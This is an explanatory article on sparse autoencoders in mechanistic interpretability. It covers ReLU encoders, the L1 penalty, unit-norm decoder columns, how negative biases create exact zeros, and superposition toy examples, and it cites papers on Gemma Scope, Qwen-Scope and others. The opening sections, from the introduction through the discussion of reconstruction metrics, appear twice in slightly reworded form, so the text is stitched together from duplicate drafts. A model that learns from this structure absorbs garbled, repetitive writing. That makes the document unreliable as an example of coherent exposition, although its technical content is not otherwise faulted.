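# ReLU activations and exact zeros in sparse autoencoder codes: how non-negativity produces sparsity and where it falls short

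## What a sparse autoencoder computes and why its code is meant to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It takes a vector from inside the larger network, turns it into a much longer vector in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. People who work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, use SAEs mostly on language models. They hope to describe the model's internal state as a short list of meaningful parts. The zeros keep that list short enough to read, since a person can read through fifty active parts but not sixty-five thousand. In the standard design, the zeros come from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

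### Activation vectors, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which later layers use. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models that the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers, this vector has 4,096 entries.

Reading such a network one neuron at a time, by looking at which texts make each neuron fire, mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites an older example from an image classifier, a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

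The usual explanation assumes that a network represents a property of its input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", by adding a particular vector to the activation, scaled up when the property is stronger. Such a property is called a feature, and its direction need not line up with any single neuron. There is some direct evidence that features add in this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was fairly close to the network's vector for a picture containing both. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave the same result, though the whole test covers only about a dozen cases.

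If features are directions, a model can hold more features than it has dimensions, provided that the directions are not all at right angles. This is called superposition. The smallest example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, a detector that measures how far the vector points along each direction reads 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two. The two false readings are called interference. When all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if no feature were active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) argues that superposition needs sparsity for this reason, because interference would otherwise cancel out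 the benefit of the extra features. Interference can be much smaller in spaces with thousands of dimensions, which have room for a great many directions that overlap only slightly.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and it is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on/off neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires on two features, even though nothing is in superposition. They had also trained networks in which only one neuron fired at a time, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. After that, they gave up on building models with cleaner neurons and turned to decomposing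 the activations of ordinary models after training.

### Why the decomposition has to be sparse

Expressing Qwen3-8B's 4,096 numbers as a weighted sum of 65,536 directions means solving 4,096 equations in 65,536 unknowns. In general, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and nearly all of them are useless as a description of what the model represents.

Sparsity narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues draw on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long vector from a short set of measurements, which is possible when most of the long vector's entries are zero. The exact version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. They tried several classic approximate methods and settled on an SAE, partly because it scales to billions of data points. They also chose it because a very strong solver might recover features that the model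 itself cannot extract from its own activations, whereas an SAE's encoder has about the same computational power as one of the model's own layers.

All of this assumes that the model's features are sparse. Where they are not, training will still produce a sparse code, but the code will describe them incorrectly.

### The standard ReLU autoencoder

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The SAE has m latents, its own hidden units, with m much larger than n. It computes

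z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to minimise, on average over many activation vectors,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder. The vector b_dec has n entries and is a baseline that the SAE subtracts from the input and adds back at the end, so the latents only need to represent how the input differs from it. Bricken and colleagues found in toy problems that their SAE failed to recover the known answer without this subtraction. They initialize b_dec to the geometric median of the data. W_enc has one row per latent, and the dot product of that row with x − b_dec measures how well the input matches the row's pattern. Adding the latent's entry in b_enc gives its pre-activation, which ReLU sets to zero if it is negative. The code z is the vector of all m resulting values.

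The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, one per latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. Writing d_i for column i, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

and every term with a zero coefficient drops out. With fifty non-zero latents, x̂ is the baseline plus fifty scaled directions.

A latent thus has two vectors, one for detecting and one for rebuilding. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector for both, which halves the memory needed for them and leaves only one to interpret. Bricken and colleagues let them differ. They observed that latents with similar dictionary directions ended up with encoder rows that pointed further apart, which helps keep one latent from firing on the other's inputs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated their work on another one-layer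 model, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's two vectors (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the latents. After a ReLU the latents are non-negative, so this is just λ times their sum. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Values of λ are hard to compare between set-ups, because they depend on the scale of the activations and on whether the loss sums or averages the squared error over the vector's entries. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.00086 for one set of dictionaries, while *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a sweep from 0.012 to 0.060.

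### Why the decoder columns have unit length

The loss as written can be lowered without making the code sparser. If we double the length of a decoder column d_i and halve the matching encoder row and bias, the pre-activation halves, and so does z_i, because ReLU(u/2) = ReLU(u)/2. The product z_i d_i is unchanged, and so is the reconstruction, but the latent's penalty is halved. Doing this ten times divides that penalty by 1,024 without changing the error or adding any zeros to the code.

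The standard remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1, and Cunningham and colleagues cite this loophole as their reason for doing so. The value z_i is then the length of the piece that latent i contributes to the reconstruction, so training can lower the penalty only by using smaller or fewer pieces. In practice, one rescales the columns after each training step. Bricken and colleagues got a slightly lower loss by also removing, before each step, the part of the gradient that would only change a column's length. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) do both in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models.

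### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Suppose an SAE with four latents has pre-activations 3.1, −0.4, 0.6 and −2.0 on some input. After the ReLU, the code is (3.1, 0, 0.6, 0). Its support, the set of non-zero latents, consists of the first and the third. Its L0, the size of the support, is 2, and its L1 norm is 3.7. L0 is the number people care about, and papers usually report its average over many inputs. The penalty uses L1 because L0 is a count that stays constant under small changes to the weights, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly.

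Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary width (the number of latents, m) of 73,728, which is 32 times the length of the activation vector. Their average L0 ranges from 80 to 320, so in the sparsest SAEs about one latent in 900 is non-zero on a given token. Widths vary greatly between projects. The largest SAE in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has 16 million latents and works on activations from GPT-4.

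Reconstruction quality usually appears as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here E means the average over the data. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. Some papers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained.

Neither number is very informative by itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a dictionary direction for every possible vector, but such a dictionary would be uninformative. Explained variance also counts all errors of the same size equally, whether or not the model's later layers are sensitive to them. To test how much the errors affect the model, one can feed x̂ back into it in place of x and measure how much worse its predictions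 become. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of its compute. On an older scale, which compares the damage with that of replacing the activations by zeros, the same SAE scores 98.2%. I trust the first figure more, because zeroing the activations is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

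## What a sparse autoencoder computes and why its code is meant to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. It turns a vector of numbers from inside the larger network into a much longer vector in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the nonzero entries. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, use SAEs mostly on language models. They hope to describe a model's internal state as a short list of meaningful parts. This requires most entries to be zero, because a person can read through fifty active parts but not sixty-five thousand. In the standard design, the zeros come from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

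### Activation vectors, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, which later layers use. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models that the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers, this vector has 4,096 entries.

Interpreting a neural network one neuron at a time, by looking at which texts make each neuron fire, often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions an older example, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

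The usual explanation for why the code should be sparse assumes that a network represents a property of its input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", by adding a particular vector to the activation, with a larger multiple where the property is stronger. Such a property is called a feature, and its direction need not line up with any single neuron. Some direct evidence supports the assumption that features add. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was a fair approximation to its vector for a picture containing both. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave the same result, but the test covered only about a dozen cases.

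If features are directions, a model can hold more of them than it has dimensions, provided that the directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. The smallest example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, measuring how far the vector points along each direction gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two. These two false readings are called interference. When all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) makes the same point in general terms, that without sparsity, interference cancels whatever the model gains from the extra features.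 Interference is far less of a problem in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because they have room for a great many directions that overlap only slightly.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and it is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single on/off neuron and four features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. They had also trained networks in which only one neuron fired at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that trying to build models with more monosemantic neurons was not a workable approach, and instead decomposed the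 activations of ordinary models after training.

### Why the decomposition has to be sparse

Expressing a 4,096-number activation vector from Qwen3-8B as a weighted sum of 65,536 directions means solving 4,096 equations in 65,536 unknowns. In general, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and nearly all of them are useless as descriptions of what the model represents.

Sparsity narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues draw on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long vector from a short set of measurements, which is possible when most of the long vector's entries are zero. The exact version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. They tried several classic approximate methods and settled on an SAE, partly because it scales to billions of data points. They were also concerned that a very strong solver might recover features that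 the model itself cannot extract from its own activations, whereas an SAE's encoder has about the same power as one of the model's own layers.

All of this assumes that the model's features are sparse. If they are not, training will still produce a sparse code, but that code will misdescribe the model.

### The standard ReLU autoencoder

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The SAE has m latents, its own hidden units, with m much larger than n. It computes

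z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to minimise, on average over many activation vectors,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder. The SAE subtracts b_dec, a vector with n entries, from the input and adds it back at the end, so the latents only have to account for departures from it. Bricken and colleagues found in toy problems that the SAE did badly without this subtraction, and they start b_dec at the geometric median of the data. W_enc has one row per latent. Multiplying a row by x − b_dec gives a number that measures how well the input matches the pattern in that row, and adding the latent's entry in b_enc gives its pre-activation. ReLU sets the pre-activation to zero if it is negative. The vector z of all m resulting values is the code.

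The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, one per latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. Writing d_i for column i, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

and every term with a zero coefficient drops out. With fifty non-zero latents, x̂ is the baseline plus fifty scaled directions.

A latent thus has two vectors, one for detecting and one for rebuilding. Cunningham and colleagues forced them to be the same, which halves the memory needed and avoids having to choose which one to interpret. Bricken and colleagues let them differ and observed that latents with similar dictionary directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart, which helps keep one latent from firing on the other's inputs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated their work on another one-layer model,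 found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's two vectors (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the latents. After a ReLU, no latent is negative, so this is just λ times their sum. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Values of λ are hard to compare across set-ups because they depend on the scale of the activations and on whether the squared error is summed or averaged over the vector's entries. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.00086 for one set of dictionaries, while *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a sweep from 0.012 to 0.060.

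### Why the decoder columns have unit length

As written, the loss can be lowered without making the code sparser or the reconstruction better. Doubling the length of a decoder column d_i and halving the matching encoder row and bias halves the pre-activation, and therefore z_i, because ReLU(u/2) = ReLU(u)/2. The product z_i d_i and the reconstruction stay the same, but the latent's share of the penalty is halved. Repeating this ten times for every latent reduces the penalty by a factor of 1,024 without changing the error or adding any zeros to the code.

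The standard remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1, and Cunningham and colleagues give this loophole as their reason for doing so. The value z_i is then the length of the piece that latent i contributes to the reconstruction, so training can lower the penalty only by using smaller or fewer pieces. In practice, the columns are rescaled after each training step. Bricken and colleagues got a slightly lower loss by removing, before each step, the part of the gradient that would only have changed a column's length. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) do both in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models.

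### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Suppose an SAE with four latents has pre-activations 3.1, −0.4, 0.6 and −2.0 on some input. The code is (3.1, 0, 0.6, 0). Its support, the set of non-zero latents, is the first and third. Its L0, the size of the support, is 2, and its L1 norm is 3.7. L0 is the number people care about, and papers usually report its average over many inputs. The penalty uses L1 because L0 is a count and so provides no useful gradient for training.

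Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary width (the number of latents, m) of 73,728, which is 32 times the length of the activation vector. They set L0 between 80 and 320, so at the sparse end roughly one latent in 900 is non-zero on a given token. Widths differ greatly between projects. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

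Reconstruction quality usually appears as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here E means the average over the data. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of 0 means it is no better than guessing the mean activation every time. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus this score.

An SAE can have good L0 and explained variance without having a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active latent, by having a dictionary direction for every possible vector, but nobody would learn anything from it. Explained variance also treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the model's later layers are sensitive to them. To test how much the errors affect the model, one can replace x with x̂ and measure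 how much worse the model's predictions become. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model with 10% of its training compute. On an older scale, which compares the damage with that of replacing the activations by zeros, the same SAE scores 98.2%. The 10% figure is more informative because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

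### From image patches to language models

Sparse coding is older than language models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of elements that would let them build any small patch of a natural photograph from only a few. The elements they found were short oriented edges, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the visual cortex. They found each patch's coefficients, which could be positive or negative, by running a separate optimisation for that patch.

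Two developments in the 2010s brought the idea closer to the modern SAE. In 2011, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio argued that ReLU units suit deep networks partly because they give true zeros. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey's k-sparse autoencoder of 2013 kept only the k largest hidden values. Meanwhile, other researchers applied sparse codes to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. Klindt and colleagues review this work. In a 2012 study by Murphy and others, a non-negative sparse code reached 92% precision on a test of human interpretability, compared with 46% for a standard dense factorisation. The two codes differed in both sparsity and sign, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the gain.

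The language-model SAEs appeared in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and had a language model write and score explanations of the latents. The latents scored better on average than neurons or the directions from older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and closely studied one with 4,096 latents. One of its latents fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. No single neuron in the model responds similarly.

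### The activation functions in current use

Recent public releases have moved away from plain ReLU. The Gemma 3 suite, announced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), uses JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a learned threshold and the unchanged pre-activation above it. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token, with k set to 50 or 100. The earlier Llama Scope suite also uses TopK, according to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026). *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which keeps an average of k pre-activations per input across a batch, as the state of the art. Plain ReLU is now used mostly for comparison, as in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which trains it beside three newer designs. The usual successors still exclude negative values. McDougall and colleagues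 state explicitly that their codes are non-negative, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes BatchTopK as a ReLU followed by the selection step. *AbsTopK* (2025), which argues for codes with both signs, notes that the original TopK also includes a ReLU. The ReLU hardly matters for TopK in practice. Gao and colleagues found the training curves indistinguishable with and without it, because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

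## How the ReLU threshold and a negative bias set latents to exactly zero

In the standard SAE, each latent computes its value without reference to the others. With w for a latent's row of W_enc and b for its entry in b_enc, the encoder's formula reduces to

z = ReLU(w · (x − b_dec) + b)

As an example, suppose activation vectors have two entries and a latent has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. If an input differs from the baseline b_dec by (3, 1), the dot product is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Adding the bias gives 1.6, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If a second input differs from the baseline by (1, 0.2), the dot product is 0.76 and the pre-activation is −0.24, so the ReLU sets the latent to 0.

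### The plane where a latent switches on

The latent switches on where w · (x − b_dec) = −b. With two-entry vectors, the points that satisfy this equation form a line. With three entries they form a plane, and people also call the equivalent flat surface in 4,096 dimensions a plane. The plane is perpendicular to w and lies −b/‖w‖ from the baseline, in the direction of w. The latent is zero on the side containing the baseline, and on the far side it equals ‖w‖ times the distance to the plane. In the example w has length 1, so the first input is 1.6 units past the line. Making b more negative pushes the plane further out, so an input needs a larger component along w before the latent fires.

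Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call the set of inputs on which a latent fires its receptive field in *Projecting Assumptions*. For a ReLU latent, this is always a half-space, everything on one side of a plane. A single latent can therefore match a concept cleanly only if a plane separates the inputs that contain the concept from those that don't. A latent with a negative bias also can't pick out only the medium strengths of a feature, because if it fires on one input, it fires more strongly on an input twice as far from the baseline in the same direction. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work on "onion" features, which depend on magnitude, as evidence that some concepts in real networks don't fit the half-space description.

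If all the inputs have the same length, the firing region is a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut takes off the surface of a ball (Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, 2014, *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*). With unit-length inputs, a unit-length w and a bias of −0.9, the latent fires only within 26 degrees of w. In high dimensions, a bias much closer to zero can exclude most directions, because almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to w. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of w with a random unit vector has a standard deviation of 1/64, so a bias of −0.043, which puts the edge of the cap at 87.5 degrees from w, excludes 99.7% of directions. Real activation vectors are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the actual figure will differ.

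An SAE with m latents has m such planes, which divide activation space into regions. Within each region, the same latents are nonzero, so the encoder is a linear map plus a constant.

### Exact zeros and small values

Hindupur and colleagues describe ReLU as a projection from the vector of pre-activations to the nearest vector with no negative entries. For the earlier pre-activations of 3.1, −0.4, 0.6 and −2.0, the nearest such vector is (3.1, 0, 0.6, 0). The second and fourth entries would have to go below zero to get closer to −0.4 and −2.0, but no entry can be negative, so both end at exactly zero despite their different pre-activations.

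Smooth activation functions have no such threshold. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), maps any number a to a value between 0 and 1. Softplus, ln(1 + e^a), is a smooth version of ReLU. GELU, which is common in language models, multiplies a by Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. These three functions give the following codes for the same four pre-activations.

| Function | a = 3.1 | a = −0.4 | a = 0.6 | a = −2.0 |
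|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.957 | 0.401 | 0.646 | 0.119 |
| Softplus | 3.144 | 0.513 | 1.037 | 0.127 |
| GELU | 3.097 | −0.138 | 0.435 | −0.046 |

Sigmoid and softplus never reach zero, and GELU does so only at a = 0, so counting active latents under these functions requires a cut-off. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, used 0.1 for sigmoid and softplus, and 0 for ReLU. In the table, all four latents are active under sigmoid and softplus with a cut-off of 0.1, but only three are with 0.15, so L0 would depend partly on the cut-off. The support, which is the set of active latents, would too. Konda and colleagues could not use this set in their analysis of sigmoid autoencoders, so they substituted an on/off approximation.

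The small values are also too numerous to ignore. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents with random unit-length dictionary directions, and 50 of them have pre-activation 3.1 while the rest are at −2.0. Under softplus, the 50 strong latents together contribute a vector of length about 22. The other 16,334 contribute only 0.127 each, but their sum has length about 16, whereas under ReLU they would contribute nothing.

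Exact zeros also save computation in the decoder. With 4,096-entry activation vectors, multiplying the whole code by the dictionary takes about 67 million multiplications, while scaling and adding only the columns for 50 nonzero latents takes 204,800. The encoder still has to compute all 16,384 pre-activations to find out which are positive, so the total work falls by roughly half.

The zeros are also stable because ReLU is flat below zero. A pre-activation can drift from −2.0 to −0.1 without changing the code. The drawback is that the reconstruction error provides no gradient for a latent on inputs where it is off. In *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, Goroshin and LeCun (2013) deliberately push units into the flat regions of their activation functions. They had to increase this pressure gradually so that the units could first move away from their random starting points.

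### Why ReLU needs a negative bias

ReLU alone gives only a weakly sparse code. If the bias is zero and the dot products are spread symmetrically around zero, each latent fires on half of all inputs. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 8,192 are then active at a time on average, which is twice the number of entries in a 4,096-entry activation vector.

How negative does the bias have to be? Suppose the dot product w · (x − b_dec) follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The latent fires when the dot product exceeds −b, which happens with probability

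firing rate = Φ(b/σ)

The average L0 is m times this rate if all latents have the same one, and this holds even if they tend to fire together. For 16,384 latents:

| Bias | Firing rate | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8,192 |
| −σ | 15.9% | 2,599 |
| −2σ | 2.28% | 373 |
| −2.74σ | 0.31% | 50 |
| −3σ | 0.13% | 22 |
| −4σ | 0.003% | 0.5 |

An L0 of 50 needs a bias near −2.74σ. Lowering the bias by another quarter of σ more than halves the number of active latents.

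The Gaussian assumption is reasonable for a latent whose encoder row is still random, but not for one that has learned a feature. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) sketch a typical trained latent, whose pre-activation is high when the feature is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. The Gaussian calculation is therefore best read as describing the pre-activations on inputs without the feature, which the bias has to keep below zero.

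The assumption of a zero mean can also fail. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the pre-activation into a shift that is the same for every input and a signal that varies. If the data have a mean μ that the SAE has not subtracted, a latent's shift is w · μ. For random unit-length rows in d dimensions, these shifts have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents. With zero bias, a latent whose shift is 3σ fires on 99.9% of inputs, and one whose shift is −3σ fires on 0.1%. The average firing rate over all latents is still one half, but if most shifts are this large, the code is nearly the same for every input. The closer b_dec is to the mean, the more of this shift is removed by subtracting it.

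Arpit and colleagues give a more general argument for the bias that does not require a Gaussian distribution. They assume that the data have mean zero and unit variance in every direction. Without an encoder bias, a unit's average pre-activation is then zero throughout training, whatever its weights. If the unit fires rarely, a few large positive pre-activations must therefore offset many small negative ones. For a unit that fires on one input in 328, as in the example above, the average pre-activation when it fires must be 327 times the average distance below zero on the other inputs. Bounded weights limit how large the positive values can get, and therefore limit sparsity.

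This informal argument suggests that sparsity is limited but still possible. A rare feature produces a few large values and many small negative ones, which leave almost no margin for noise. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on one input in 328 and 0 on the rest. Subtracting the mean puts the dot product at −0.003 on those other inputs. Gaussian interference with a standard deviation of 0.1 would then make the latent fire on about 49% of them. A negative bias adds margin by moving these values further below zero.

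Experiments by Arpit and colleagues also suggest that the bias affects sparsity. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on handwritten digits and on small patches of photographs, holding the weight vectors at length 1. Two of their training penalties do not act on the bias of a ReLU unit, and strengthening these penalties left the fraction of active units unchanged. With sigmoid units, where the same penalties do act on the bias, the fraction fell steadily. However, ReLU autoencoders trained to remove noise from their inputs became sparser as the noise increased, even though the simplified theory predicted no effect on the bias there either. Arpit and colleagues traced this to a term that averages out in the theory but remains when training on finite samples.

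### How the bias gets its value

In the standard SAE, the L1 penalty pushes a latent's bias down whenever the latent fires. Negative biases are also common in older autoencoders. Konda and colleagues noted that hidden biases tend to become large and negative under several kinds of regularised training.

Another option is to set the firing rate more directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal research note, describes using a sample of data to choose each latent's starting bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. With a million latents, that is one input in a hundred, or a bias of about −2.33σ under the Gaussian assumption. These SAEs use JumpReLU, so the 2.33σ is measured from the JumpReLU threshold instead of from zero. About 10,000 latents fire per input at the start, and training has to reduce that number.

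In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) control how often latents fire by adjusting the biases directly during training, instead of leaving them to the ordinary optimiser. They divide the latents into groups and give each group a target firing rate half that of the previous group. Every 50 training steps, they lower the bias of any latent that fires more often than its target and raise the bias of any that fires on fewer than one input in a million. The biases must stay between −1 and 0, on inputs scaled to length 1. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method matched TopK's trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and the latents were more consistent across random starting points. The result suggests that moving the thresholds can replace a sparsity penalty.

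However, the encoder bias b_enc does not always show the whole threshold. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposes that encoder weights can act as extra bias. Suppose one neuron of the language model is almost always near 0, and its entry in b_dec is 0.2. After subtracting b_dec, the encoder receives about −0.2 from that neuron on nearly every input. A weight of 0.5 on the neuron then lowers the pre-activation by about 0.1, as a more negative b_enc would. Anthropic found that almost all latents put similar weight on such weakly active neurons. Comparing b_enc across latents can therefore be misleading unless one also accounts for these contributions.

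### Five features in a plane

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them using a bias and a ReLU. When each feature was active on 5% of inputs, the best solutions arranged the five feature directions in a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

Take five unit-length directions of this kind, let the encoder rows equal them, and set b_dec to zero. If feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the others are off, each latent's dot product is the cosine of its angle to direction 1:

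1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

The correct code is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the last four readings are interference. Their squares add to 1.5. ReLU removes the two negative readings, which account for 1.31 of that total, and leaves latent 1 unchanged. This is why Elhage and colleagues call negative interference "free" when only one feature is active.

ReLU does not help identify the strongest feature here, since latent 1 already has the largest reading. Zephaniah Roe and Rick Goldstein make this point in *alternative models of superposition*, an informal post in which they express low confidence. They trained a model with 100 features in two dimensions and no ReLU, scoring it only on a designated active feature. In one run, 31 of the 100 features each had the highest output when presented alone. A commenter objected that the task is much easier if false readings on inactive features are not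 penalized. That seems right, and it fits the pentagon, where ReLU is needed because the other outputs have to be zero.

This removal does no harm as long as only one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum has length 0.618 and points along direction 2. Latent 2 then has the largest reading, although feature 2 is absent. No encoder could tell the two cases apart from this vector alone, because feature 2 at strength 0.618 produces the same vector. When each feature is active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only about 2% have two or more.

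When only feature 1 is active, two other latents still have false activations of 0.309 after the ReLU. A bias of −0.31 on every latent brings their pre-activations just below zero, so the ReLU sets them to exactly zero and only latent 1 stays non-zero. But the bias also lowers latent 1 from 1 to 0.69. Multiplying the encoder rows and biases by 1/0.69, or about 1.45, restores it to 1. Elhage and colleagues also found a slight negative bias in their trained pentagons, with the weights rescaled to compensate.

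But the correction is exact at only one strength. Here are the values of latent 1 and its two neighbours, latents 2 and 5, when feature 1 has strength 0.5, 1 or 2.

| Strength of feature 1 | Latent 1, bias −0.31 | Each neighbour, bias −0.31 | Latent 1, rescaled | Each neighbour, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 2.45 | 0.45 |

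Without rescaling, latent 1 is too low by 0.31 at every strength above the threshold. With rescaling, it is still too low below strength 1 and is too high above it. At strength 2, the neighbours are also nonzero when they should be zero, because interference grows in proportion to the feature's strength while the bias stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues drew feature strengths from between 0 and 1, where a bias of −0.31 always sets the neighbours to zero.

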